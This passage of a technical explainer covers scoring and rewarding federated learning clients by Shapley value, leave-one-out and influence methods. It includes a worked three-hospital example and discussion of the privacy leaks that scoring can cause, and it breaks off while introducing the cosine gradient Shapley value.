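# Rewarding federated learning clients by Shapley value and marginal contribution, and the privacy leaks this can cause

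## Federated learning, the Shapley value and the threats to privacy

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine learning model without pooling their data. Each party, or client, keeps its records on its own machines, trains a copy of the model there, and sends a central server only the resulting changes. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016) introduced the term to describe training on mobile phones, whose photos and typed text are often too private or too bulky to upload. Researchers have since proposed the method for hospitals, banks and drug companies, which often cannot share records for legal or commercial reasons.

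Clients rarely bring equally useful data, so many schemes score each client by how much it improved the shared model and reward it accordingly. The best-known basis for these scores is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group has earned together. However, calculating each client's contribution can require access to information that federated learning would otherwise let clients keep private.

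### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a typical round into five steps:

1. The server selects the clients that will take part.
2. These clients download the current model, which is in essence a long list of numbers called parameters.
3. Each client trains the model on its own records. It takes a small batch of records, computes the gradient (how the model's error would change with each parameter), moves the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this with further batches.
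4. The server collects the clients' updates and combines them. An update is the client's parameters after local training minus the parameters it downloaded.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round begins.

Federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed, combines the updates in proportion to the number of records behind them. If client i holds nᵢ of the n records in total and sends the update Δᵢ, the model M changes from round t to round t+1 as follows:

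M(t+1) = M(t) + Σᵢ (nᵢ/n) Δᵢ

Suppose three clients hold 500, 300 and 200 records, and their updates to one parameter are +0.4, +0.1 and −0.2. The server raises that parameter by 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.19. Clients take many local steps before they report because communication is the main constraint on phones. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds in their experiments than with a method that sends one gradient per round.

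The weights nᵢ/n depend only on how many records each client holds, not on whether the records are accurate or whether another client already holds similar ones, so they are a poor measure of what a client contributed.

### Phones and organisations

Researchers distinguish between cross-device and cross-silo federated learning. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other small devices, and there may be as many as ten billion of them, according to Avent and colleagues. Each device will probably take part only once in training a model, the server cannot address it individually, and 5% or more of the devices in a round may drop out. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations. There are usually no more than a hundred of them, according to *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022), and the same organisations can take part in every round.

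Scoring clients is much easier in cross-silo federated learning. The server can follow a client from one round to the next, it has an identifiable organisation to pay, and the possible groupings of clients are few enough to evaluate, at least in a small federation. Most of the reward schemes discussed below therefore assume this setting. However, federated learning is better established in the cross-device setting, which has the best-known production systems, as *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), an interview study with cross-silo practitioners, points out.

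Organisations in federated learning usually hold different records with the same features, as when several hospitals each record the same measurements for their own patients. In vertical federated learning, they hold different features of the same people, as when a bank and a shop have the same customers.

### Why clients want unequal rewards

Members of a cross-silo federation are often competitors. A bank with a large, carefully labelled set of fraud cases may hesitate to join if a rival with little to offer will receive the same model. Avent and colleagues call this a free-rider problem and mention paying clients or giving them final models of different quality as remedies. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2023) likewise argues that organisations' data may differ substantially in size, quality and distribution, and that high contributors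 need compensation to cooperate.

The simplest scheme would pay clients for each record they report having. *GTG-Shapley* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reviews several such schemes and objects that they rely on truthful reports. Even a truthful count can mislead, because ten thousand near-duplicates may improve a model less than two hundred cases of a disease that appears in no other client's data. Since the server cannot inspect the records, it has to judge them by their effect on the model.

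### The Shapley value

Three definitions make "effect on the model" precise. A coalition S is any subset of the n clients, including the empty set and the full set N. A utility function v assigns each coalition a number v(S), which in federated learning is usually the test accuracy of the model built from that coalition's updates. The marginal contribution of client i to a coalition S that it has not joined is the change in utility when it joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

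A client's marginal contribution depends heavily on who is there already. With ten clients and a standard set of handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found that whichever client came first always appeared to add a great deal, while latecomers appeared to add little. Lloyd Shapley's answer, first published in 1953, was to average over every order in which the players could arrive. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". As a formula, the Shapley value of client i is

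φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of clients in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution. The first is the share of all n! joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i: they can arrive in |S|! different orders, and the clients that come after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders.

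The case for calling this division fair rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the clients' scores add up to the utility of all clients together.
- Symmetry: two clients that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same score.
- Null player: a client that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- Linearity: if a utility function is the sum of two others, each client's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

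No other rule satisfies all four. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, lists only three axioms, because Shapley's original version of efficiency already covers null players.

Linearity is the axiom that researchers in this field dispute. In *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) give it little practical weight because clients' contributions do not simply add up when training is nonlinear and sequential. That is true of the contributions, but the axiom concerns adding utility functions, which has a practical use. Zheng and colleagues, for example, compute a Shapley value in each round and add these values across rounds. Linearity makes the total a Shapley value for the summed utility.

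The axioms leave open the choice of utility function, which considerably affects the scores. For example, a test set that resembles one hospital's patients will tend to favour that hospital. Shapley's use of a single number v(S) also requires that the players measure their gains on a common scale and can transfer them freely among themselves. Money meets this condition reasonably well, but accuracy does not, because one hospital cannot give another three percentage points. A federation therefore still needs a rule for turning scores into rewards.

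### A game with three hospitals

Suppose hospitals A, B and C train a diagnostic model together. For any group S of these hospitals, let v(S) be the test accuracy of the model trained on that group's data, in percentage points above a baseline model that uses none of the three hospitals' data.

| Coalition | Utility |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 40 |
| B | 30 |
| C | 10 |
| A and B | 60 |
| A and C | 50 |
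| B and C | 40 |
| A, B and C | 66 |

The hospitals could join in six orders. In the order A, B, C, hospital A raises utility from 0 to 40, B raises it to 60, and C raises it to 66, so they add 40, 20 and 6. The same calculation applies to the other five orders.

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 20 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 30 | 30 | 6 |
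| B, C, A | 26 | 30 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 26 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 202 | 142 | 52 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 33.67 | 23.67 | 8.67 |

The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. With three clients, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member and 1/3 when it has two. A's value is therefore 40/3 + 30/6 + 40/6 + 26/3 = 33.67. Apart from rounding, the three values add up to 66, as efficiency requires.

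Each hospital's Shapley value is lower than the result it achieves alone, because the gains overlap. A and B reach 60 together, 10 points less than the sum of their separate results. The separate results of all three hospitals sum to 80. Subtracting the 10-point overlap between A and B leaves 70, but the three reach only 66 together, so adding C creates a further overlap of 4 points. The Shapley value splits the 10 points equally between A and B, and the 4 points equally among all three. A therefore loses 5 and 1.33 points from its 40, B loses the same from its 30, and C loses only 1.33 from its 10. An equal split of the 66 points would give each hospital 22, more than twice what C achieves alone.

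This calculation needed the utility of all eight coalitions. Ten clients can form 1,024 coalitions and twenty can form more than a million, so most schemes approximate the Shapley value.

### What an attacker could learn, and the main defences

Every row in the first table except the empty one stands for a model that someone had to build and test, including models from one hospital's update alone. *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two privacy risks. Computing Shapley values can expose data or models derived from data, and someone can use the finished values to infer information about the records behind them.

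Much of the research assumes an honest-but-curious adversary, which follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn as much as it can from the messages it receives. A malicious adversary may also tamper with the training process.

Gradient inversion attacks reconstruct training examples from a client's update. In the early versions, the attacker starts with dummy records and labels, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them until that gradient matches the one the client sent. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists extensions to large batches, leakage over several rounds, and text. However, *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) warns of a gap between controlled demonstrations and the risk in realistic deployments.

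Membership inference is a more modest attack that infers whether a given record was in the training data. It often works because models tend to fit their training records better than new ones. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information, such as a person's diagnosis when the training data came only from patients with a certain disease.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the sum of the updates but no single update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) develops a version in which each pair of clients agrees on a random mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum. In the three-hospital game, this would leave the server with the first and last utilities, 0 and 66, but none of the six in between, which is why Jaramillo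 Velez and colleagues call the Shapley value incompatible with secure aggregation.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from an output, usually by adding random noise. A randomised procedure F is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outputs O, Pr[F(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[F(D′) ∈ O]. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The definition can also cover a client's entire dataset instead of one record.

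Secure aggregation hides the individual updates but leaves their sum exact, which may still be informative, particularly when there are few clients. Differential privacy can also protect the sum, the final model or the scores, with some loss of accuracy.

### Who might attack

The server is usually the best-placed attacker. Without secure aggregation, it receives every update in every round, and it usually computes the scores too. Zheng and colleagues assume that all parties are honest-but-curious and do not collude, because they are law-abiding organisations. The assumption is plausible for a hospital consortium, but no cryptography enforces it.

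Another client sees less, only the shared model in each round it joins and its own update. In a federation of two, either client can still work out the other's share of the change in the model by subtracting its own. Secure aggregation does not prevent this. Rewards also give clients a reason to misbehave that training alone does not. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues therefore assume that clients train honestly, because they all want a good model, but become selfish once scoring begins.

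Finally, an outsider may see the final model or the payments. Avent and colleagues consider outsiders less of a concern, and other clients more of one, in many cross-silo projects, where only the participants receive the model. However, more people may see the payments than the model. If a federation settles payments on a public blockchain such as Ethereum, where data are visible by default, anyone can read them.

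## Computing Shapley values from client updates

The three-hospital game required a separate model for each of the eight coalitions. In federated learning, each model takes a complete training run of many rounds in which only the coalition's members participate. Since n clients can form 2ⁿ coalitions, every additional client doubles the number of training runs.

Wei, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning*, measured this computing time on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters grouped by writer. With a small neural network on a single machine, the exact Shapley values took 14 minutes for three clients, 1.8 hours for six and almost 27 hours for ten. The order in which clients join a coalition does not affect the model they train together, so 1,024 training runs are enough for ten clients. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for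 Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) instead gives the number of retrainings as 10! = 3,628,800, one for each order in which the ten clients can join. Wei and colleagues put the time needed to retrain for every order at 6.8 billion seconds, or more than 200 years.

Clients do much of this work, because they have to train and send updates again in every extra run. The server can reduce the work by evaluating fewer coalitions or by obtaining a coalition's model without training it. Most estimators for federated learning do both.

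### Rebuilding coalition models from saved updates

Song, Tong and Wei (2019), in *Profit Allocation for Federated Learning*, replaced retraining with arithmetic. The clients train together once, as usual, and the server saves the update that each of them sends in each round. To obtain the model of a coalition S, the server combines only the updates of its members:

M_S = M + Σ (nᵢ/n_S) Δᵢ, summed over the clients i in S,

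where M is the model before the updates and n_S is the number of records that the coalition holds. In the earlier example, three clients held 500, 300 and 200 records, and their updates to one parameter were +0.4, +0.1 and −0.2. All three together raised the parameter by 0.19. Without the third client, the weights become 5/8 and 3/8 and the parameter rises by 0.29. Without the first, the weights become 3/5 and 2/5 and it falls by 0.02. The server does the same for every other parameter, runs the rebuilt model on a test set and obtains v(S) without contacting any client.

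Song and colleagues proposed two versions. In the one-round version, the server waits until training is over. For each coalition, it then starts from the initial model and applies that coalition's updates from every round in order. With n clients, it has to test 2ⁿ models. In the multi-round version, the server rebuilds the coalition models in every round, starting from the current shared model. It computes Shapley values for each round and adds them up after the last one. With ten clients and 100 rounds, the one-round version takes 1,024 evaluations and the multi-round version takes 102,400.

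Both versions are approximations, because each client computed its updates from a model that all the clients had trained. If hospital A had trained only with hospital B, they would have had a different model after the first round, and A's next update would have been different too. In the one-round version, this error can build up as the rebuilt model moves away from the one the clients used to compute their updates. The multi-round version prevents this by returning to the shared model each round, but it measures how much a client helps a model that everyone has trained so far, rather than what a coalition could have achieved by itself. The multi-round version is still used, for example in *FedRandom* (2026).

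### A Shapley value for each round

Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, turned this per-round calculation into a definition. They argued that the ordinary Shapley value depends on two assumptions that fail in federated learning. One is that the server can find the utility of every coalition, which it cannot do if only some clients take part in a round. The other is that the order of training makes no difference. Updates usually shrink as training goes on, so the same data may have more influence if they enter early.

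Let Iₜ be the m clients that the server selects in round t, and let Uₜ(S) be the utility of the shared model after the server adds only the updates of S to it. A selected client's federated Shapley value in that round is its ordinary Shapley value in the game whose players are the clients in Iₜ and whose utility function is Uₜ. Every other client receives zero. A client's final score is the sum of its values over all rounds. The values in one round add up to the improvement in utility in that round, and the final scores add up to the improvement over all of training.

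The exact calculation takes 2ᵐ evaluations per round for m clients. Wang and colleagues also gave two sampling methods. In the simpler one, the server draws random joining orders and averages each client's marginal contributions. To keep every client's error in a round below ε with probability 1 − δ, the server needs about m × (2r²/ε²) × log(2m/δ) evaluations, where r is the largest possible marginal contribution. With ten clients, r = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 12,000 evaluations, compared with 1,024 for the exact calculation. Under these settings, sampling needs fewer evaluations than the exact calculation once there are around fifteen clients, or sooner if the marginal contributions are known to be small.

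The other method borrows from group testing, in which a laboratory pools samples to run fewer tests. The server evaluates random subsets of updates and uses the results to estimate the differences between the clients' values. It then estimates one client's value directly and calculates the rest from the differences. The number of evaluations grows with (log m)² instead of m log m, which mainly helps when a round has many clients.

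Wang and colleagues describe the coordinator in ordinary federated learning as collecting an aggregate of the updates, but their algorithm for computing Shapley values takes each selected client's separate model as input. The method therefore avoids extra communication only if the clients were already sending updates that the coordinator could read individually.

### Why identical clients can score differently

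Setting an unselected client's value to zero makes its score depend partly on chance. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning*, using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and ten clients, two of which had identical data. Each run had ten rounds of training, with three randomly selected clients per round. In 65% of the 50 runs, the scores of the two identical clients differed by more than half of the larger score.

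Client selection explains much of this. When the server picks three of ten clients at random, it has a 47% chance of picking exactly one of a given pair. Over ten rounds, this is almost certain to happen at least once, and a client has a 3% chance of never being picked. The two clients have the same expected score, but a federation normally trains its model only once, so neither can count on receiving that score. The problem disappears if every client takes part in every round, as is common in cross-silo federated learning.

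Fan and colleagues treated the missing utilities as gaps in a table with one row for each round and one column for each of the 2ᴺ possible coalitions of the N clients. Each entry is how much that coalition's updates would reduce the test loss in that round. If the server selects three of ten clients, it can fill in only eight of the 1,024 entries in that round's row, one for each subset of the three.

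The server can estimate the remaining entries because coalitions with similar data have similar columns and neighbouring rounds have similar rows. A few underlying patterns therefore account for most of the variation, so the table is close to a low-rank matrix. The server gives each round t a short vector wₜ and each coalition S a short vector h_S, chosen so that the products wₜ · h_S match the known entries as closely as possible. It then fills each gap with the corresponding product, much as a recommender system predicts a viewer's rating of a film from other ratings. Finally, it computes Shapley values from the completed table.

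Fan and colleagues proved that the table has approximately low rank when the loss function is smooth and strongly convex. Neural networks do not meet this condition, but in their experiments the tables for a fully connected network and a convolutional network were also close to low rank. They also showed that a small error in completing the table leads to a proportionately small difference between the scores of identical clients.

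The method needs at least one round in which every client sends its update. This requires little communication. With ten clients and three selected per round, it takes about as much as four ordinary rounds. However, the estimates depend heavily on the full round because it provides the only known entry for each of the 848 coalitions, out of 1,024, that have more than three members.

On all four datasets that Fan and colleagues tried, identical clients usually received more similar scores than under the federated Shapley value. To save time, the server can sample joining orders and complete only the columns it needs, so the computation grows roughly with T × N² × log N. Fan and colleagues checked the completed scores against a table they filled by computing every client's update in every round. They did not retrain each coalition, so their results show how well the method recovers missing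 updates but not how closely the scores match the exact Shapley value.

### Skipping evaluations with GTG-Shapley

Once the server no longer retrains models, testing them takes most of the time. Liu and colleagues profiled the multi-round method with ten clients and found that evaluating the rebuilt models took about 98.5% of the running time. Their method, GTG-Shapley, uses the same saved updates and test set but skips evaluations in two places where they are unlikely to change the result.

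- **Between rounds:** The server compares the shared model's accuracy before and after the round. If the difference is below a threshold, every client receives zero for that round and the server rebuilds no coalition models.
- **Within a round:** The server goes through a random joining order and adds one client's update at a time. As soon as the accuracy is close enough to that of the full model, it stops and gives the remaining clients zero for that order.

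The sampling of orders is "guided" because the server rotates the clients through the first few positions and randomizes the rest. Clients early in an order get most of the gain, so without this rotation, a client that happened to appear late in most of the sampled orders would score too low. The server keeps drawing orders until the estimates change by less than 5% on average.

The number of evaluations grows at a rate between T log N and T × N log N, depending on how quickly the gains level off. In experiments with ten clients and evenly distributed MNIST data, Liu and colleagues' method was 7.4 times faster than the next fastest.

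Stopping early can also shift the scores. In the three-hospital game, suppose the server stops when accuracy is within 7 points of the final 66. In the orders A, B, C and B, A, C, hospitals A and B have already reached 60, so C receives zero instead of 6. A's and B's values stay the same, but C's falls from 8.67 to 6.67, a loss of almost a quarter. With only three clients, stopping early would not save time, because the server already knows the accuracy of the full model. In a larger federation it saves a lot of time, but the loss can still fall mainly on clients with small contributions. The thresholds therefore affect payments as well as computing time, and members of a federation may want to agree on them in advance.

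### How accurate the rebuilt values are

Liu and colleagues compared their estimates with exact values from full retraining. They divided MNIST among ten clients in five ways: evenly, with different digits at different clients, with different amounts of data, with some wrong labels, and with noise in the images. The distance between the estimated and exact values stayed below 0.01 except when the clients held different digits. If ten clients share an accuracy gain of about 0.8 fairly evenly, a distance of 0.01 is an error of around 4%.

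Wei and colleagues obtained much worse results for the same method. They measured relative error, the distance between the estimated and exact values divided by the size of the exact values. A perfect estimate has an error of 0, and an estimate of zero for every client has an error of 1. The table shows their results for a small neural network on FEMNIST and on Adult, a dataset of census records. The multi-round method is a later variant that gives earlier rounds more weight.

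| Method | Time, 3 clients (FEMNIST) | Time, 10 clients (FEMNIST) | Error, 10 clients (FEMNIST) | Error, 10 clients (Adult) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, with retraining | 842 s | 95,985 s | 0 | 0 |
| One-round | 12 s | 1,414 s | 3.09 | 0.99 |
| Multi-round | 29 s | 3,764 s | 0.83 | 3.83 |
| GTG-Shapley | 47 s | 1,086 s | 0.85 | 3.95 |
| Key coalitions, with retraining | 258 s | 568 s | 0.02 | 0.08 |

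By this measure, the rebuilt values were at best slightly better than giving everyone zero, and sometimes much worse. The measure may overstate the problem for payments. If every score were a fifth of its correct size, the error would be 0.8, but a federation dividing a fixed budget would still pay every client correctly because the proportions would be right. Scores with the wrong proportions could have the same error.

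The gap between the two sets of results is too large to ignore, even though the datasets and training settings differed and each team found its own method the most accurate. A federation that wants to use rebuilt values could check them against full retraining in a small pilot with three or four clients, where the exact calculation is feasible.

### Retraining a few small coalitions

Tong and Wei helped introduce reconstruction in 2019, but in 2025 they and their colleagues argued for a return to retraining, with far fewer coalitions. Their method, the last in the table, relies on the observation that a client usually adds most to small coalitions, because a model that has already learned from many clients has less room to improve. On FEMNIST with ten clients, using only coalitions of at most two members brought the error below 1%.

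The server sets a budget of training runs. It evaluates all coalitions up to the largest size that fits the budget, then uses the remaining runs for some coalitions of the next size, chosen so that every client appears equally often. For ten clients, Wei and colleagues allowed 32 runs. The empty coalition and the ten single clients use 11 of these, which leaves up to 21 for pairs. The server then applies Shapley's formula to the coalitions it has evaluated and ignores the others.

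This method took less than ten minutes on FEMNIST, while computing the exact values took almost 27 hours. With ten clients, it was even faster than the one-round method, in which the server does no training but has to test 1,024 models. It also works for models that the server cannot rebuild by adding updates, such as XGBoost decision trees.

In the three-hospital game, using only coalitions of up to two members gives A, B and C values of 25, 18.33 and 6.67. These add up to 50 instead of 66, but each hospital's share of the total changes by only about one percentage point. The shares would be less reliable if a client were useful mainly in large coalitions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Contributions Estimation in Federated Learning* that a small number of complementary records can greatly improve a model once it has enough general data. A method that looks only at single clients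 and pairs could therefore miss most of the contribution of a hospital with a few cases of a rare disease.

### Owen sampling and clustering

Other recent work keeps the rebuilt models and tries to get more from each evaluation. KhademSohi, Hemmati and colleagues (2025), in *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning*, use an identity that the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1972. Suppose every other client joins a coalition independently with probability q, and let eᵢ(q) be client i's expected marginal contribution to it. The Shapley value is the average of eᵢ(q) over all q from 0 to 1:

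φᵢ = ∫₀¹ eᵢ(q) dq

If each of the other n − 1 clients joins independently with probability q, a particular coalition of s clients forms with probability qˢ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ. Averaging this probability over q from 0 to 1 gives s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the weight in Shapley's formula. The server therefore picks a few values of q, draws random coalitions at each, and stops adding clients when little accuracy remains to be gained.

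KhademSohi and colleagues used two values of q and four evaluations per client, so a round with ten clients took 40 evaluations and about 0.2 seconds. The server needs each client's returned model and a small evaluation set of its own. The proof that the estimates converge to the Shapley value requires many values of q and many draws, so it is little evidence of their accuracy with so few evaluations.

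KhademSohi and colleagues did not measure that accuracy in their experiments either. They used the scores to select and weight clients, and compared the accuracy of the resulting models. They report improvements of up to 23%, which must be a relative figure, since the largest gap in their results, over the weakest competing estimator, is under 14 percentage points. In 24 of 30 settings, Owen sampling was either less than 1.2 points ahead of ordinary random sampling of joining orders or slightly behind it.

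*Rewarding the Heroes* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces the number of players. The server compresses each client's gradient with a random projection and groups clients with similar gradients, forming about √N groups. It then estimates each group's Shapley value by adding the groups in random orders and measuring the loss on a validation set. It divides each group's value among its clients according to how well their gradients agree with the gradient on the validation set, and gives nothing to clients whose gradients point against it.

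On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, this took less than fifteen seconds, compared with more than five hours for a method that samples orders and stops early. Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation above 0.93 with exact Shapley values, so the method puts clients in nearly the right order. But rank correlation does not measure whether the sizes of the scores are right, and this method deliberately changes them. The division within a group is exponential, so at the chosen setting a client whose gradient agrees especially well can receive 148 times as much as an average member. This may help identify the best clients, but it would divide money very differently from the Shapley value.

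### Scores without testing coalition models

Two methods from 2026 avoid testing coalition models. *Ripple Shapley* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, AAAI 2026) scores each training record instead of each client. The score has two parts. The "drop" is the record's immediate effect. During training, the client estimates how much a step on that record changes the loss on a validation example. The "ripple" is the record's effect on later rounds, which arises because a change to the model in one round affects where all the clients start in the next. The server tracks this effect using an approximation of the curvature of the loss. In the experiments, most ripple values had settled after about twenty rounds.

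Ripple Shapley took 985 seconds to compute these scores over 100 rounds, about twice as long as training without scores. The federated Shapley value of Wang and colleagues took 49 times as long as Ripple Shapley, and two other earlier methods based on the Shapley value took 4.6 and 62 times as long. Zeng and colleagues do not report the error relative to exact values. They argue that numerical agreement is weak evidence of usefulness in federated learning, and instead show that weighting clients by their scores makes training more robust to poor data.

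Ripple Shapley also uses a different idea of fairness. If two clients hold identical data but one joins only in the final rounds, the late client receives a lower score. Zeng and colleagues defend this by comparing it to the advantage of entering a market early, while Fan and colleagues regard unequal scores for identical data as a defect. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the reason for the late start matters, since a client that chose to wait has less reason to complain than one that the server did not select.

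Kuznetsov and Wang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, change the utility function. In each round, the server trains the shared model briefly on 500 images of its own and treats the resulting change, Δ_val, as a reference. The utility of a coalition depends on how close its average update Δ_S comes to that reference:

v(S) = 1 / (1 + ‖Δ_S − Δ_val‖² / ‖Δ_val‖²)

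A perfect match has a utility of 1 and the empty coalition has a utility of 1/2, so the scores in a round add up to at most 1/2. The server draws 20 joining orders per round. With ten selected clients, it computes up to 200 utilities, but each is only a distance between two lists of numbers and takes much less computation than a pass through a test set.

Kuznetsov and Wang tested the method with 100 clients on the image dataset CIFAR-10, using the scores as weights when combining updates. When 20 of the clients deliberately mislabelled their images, all 20 ended with a weight of zero, and the final model was more accurate than with the three other methods they tried. But many honest clients with an unusual mix of images also received a weight of zero. This may be acceptable for training a robust model, but paying clients by these scores would penalise those whose data differ most from the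 server's 500 images. Kuznetsov and Wang did not compare the scores with exact Shapley values.

### Separate updates and a test set

The methods in which the server rebuilds or compares updates all require it to have each client's update separately, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation. The one-round version also requires the server to keep these updates until the end of training. For a model with ten million parameters, ten clients and 100 rounds, this would be about 40 gigabytes of individual updates, which are the input to a gradient inversion attack. In the multi-round methods, the server can delete the updates after each round, although it still receives every one.

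The alternatives also reveal information about individual clients to the server. Cheng and colleagues' method partly obscures the gradients with a random projection, but the server applies the projection after receiving them, and Cheng and colleagues state that it does not formally guarantee differential privacy. In Ripple Shapley, clients send a score for each record and a summary of the curvature in addition to their updates. Retraining small coalitions starts with single clients, so the server obtains a model trained on each client's data alone. Some protocols let the server compute Shapley values on encrypted updates, but they take considerably longer.

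Nearly all these methods also need a test or validation set that the clients accept as fair. Liu and colleagues used 8,920 test images, and KhademSohi and colleagues set aside 1% of each dataset. Researchers can take such a set from their experimental data, but a real federation may have no neutral source for one. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* lists the need to agree on a test set and the computing cost as the two main limitations of the Shapley value. Chen and colleagues review utility functions that need no test set, such as the similarity between a coalition's gradients and those of the whole federation. These still require information about each coalition, and similarity to the majority can be a poor measure of the value of unusual data.

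## Leave-one-out and gradient-similarity scores

Two simpler kinds of score avoid most of the computation needed to estimate a Shapley value. A leave-one-out score uses only one of a client's many marginal contributions. A gradient-similarity score compares the directions of the clients' updates, so it needs no test set.

### The leave-one-out score

A client's leave-one-out score is the utility of all clients together minus the utility without that client:

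LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N \ {i})

A client's leave-one-out score is its marginal contribution when it joins last. In the three-hospital game, the full group reaches 66 points. It would reach 40 without A, 50 without B and 60 without C, so their scores are 26, 16 and 6.

These scores add up to 48 instead of 66 because A and B overlap by 10 points and all three hospitals overlap by 4. Unlike the Shapley value, leave-one-out deducts the full overlap from every hospital involved. It therefore deducts 10 points twice and 4 points three times, a total of 32 instead of 14, which accounts for the missing 18. The scores can also add up to more than the total when clients complement each other. If two clients achieve nothing separately but 50 points together, each scores 50 and the scores add up to 100.

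A federation with a fixed budget can rescale the scores. A, B and C would then receive 54%, 33% and 13% of the budget, close to their Shapley shares of 51%, 36% and 13%. But rescaling cannot help a client whose score is zero. Suppose hospital D joins with an exact copy of A's data, and the copy leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. Removing either A or D now makes no difference, because the other has the same records. Both score zero, and B and C share the whole budget. The Shapley value would give A and D 18 points each.

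*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves a general version of this result for a simplified setting where records fall into groups and only the first record from each group improves the model. If every group has at least two records, all leave-one-out scores are zero, while the Shapley value divides each group's worth equally among its records. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) gives an example using a small two-dimensional dataset in which only three records had nonzero leave-one-out scores. After every record was duplicated, all leave-one-out scores were zero, but most of the nonzero values based on game theory stayed nonzero.

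*Data Shapley* (2019) rejects leave-one-out because it does not meet the paper's conditions for equitable valuation. But leave-one-out violates only one of the four Shapley axioms, efficiency. Giving a score of zero to a client that often adds something does not violate the null player axiom.

The main advantage of leave-one-out is that it needs little computation. Ten clients require 11 utilities, compared with 1,024 for exact Shapley values. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, calls it less principled than GTG-Shapley but much faster to compute, and uses both. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compared leave-one-out with Shapley values from full retraining in federations of nine clients. The rank correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.75 across four image datasets, where 1 means that both scores put the clients in the same order and a value around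 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Leave-one-out also became less accurate in larger federations. On CIFAR-10, its correlation with multi-round Shapley values fell from 0.79 with six clients to 0.43 with fifteen. Overlap between clients may explain part of this drop, since each additional client makes the others easier to replace.

The scores can also change considerably during training. Pan, Xu and colleagues computed them for every round in *Towards Fair Graph Federated Learning via Incentive Mechanisms* (2023). All clients had positive scores on CIFAR-10, but on PROTEINS, a dataset of graphs, two honest clients made the shared model worse, and another was harmful at first but later contributed the most.

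### Influence estimates

Influence functions estimate the effect of leaving data out without retraining the model. Koh and Liang brought this idea from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017. *LIA* (2022), a paper on judging data quality in federated learning, gives their formula for the influence of a training record z on the loss for a test record z′:

I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training record z, and H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves. Multiplying ∇L(z) by −H⁻¹ gives an estimate of how the trained parameters would move if z counted slightly more. Multiplying the result by ∇L(z′) gives the estimated change in test loss. Multiplying this influence by −1/n gives an estimate of the effect of removing z from n records. Adding up these effects for a client's records gives an estimate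 of the effect of removing the client.

The formula is accurate only for small changes, and removing an organisation from a cross-silo federation can be a large change. Suppose the model is simply the average of all records. If a client holds a share p of the records, the formula estimates the shift in the average from removing that client as 1 − p times the true shift. The error is negligible for one record in a million, but for a hospital with half the data, the estimate is only half the true shift.

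The Hessian is also a problem because it has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. Approximate methods avoid writing it out, but *Lazy But Effective* (2025) warns that they offer no guarantee of quality for models with non-differentiable parts. Because the server also has no access to the clients' records, *Toward Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning* (2020) estimates the effect of removing a whole client instead of individual records.

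### The cosine gradient Shapley value

Leave-one-out and influence estimates still need test data that the clients accept. Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, instead treat the clients' combined update as the standard. The server first rescales every client's update to the same length, Γ. It then combines the rescaled updates of a coalition S into u_S and those of all clients into u_N. The utility of the coalition is the cosine of the angle between the two:

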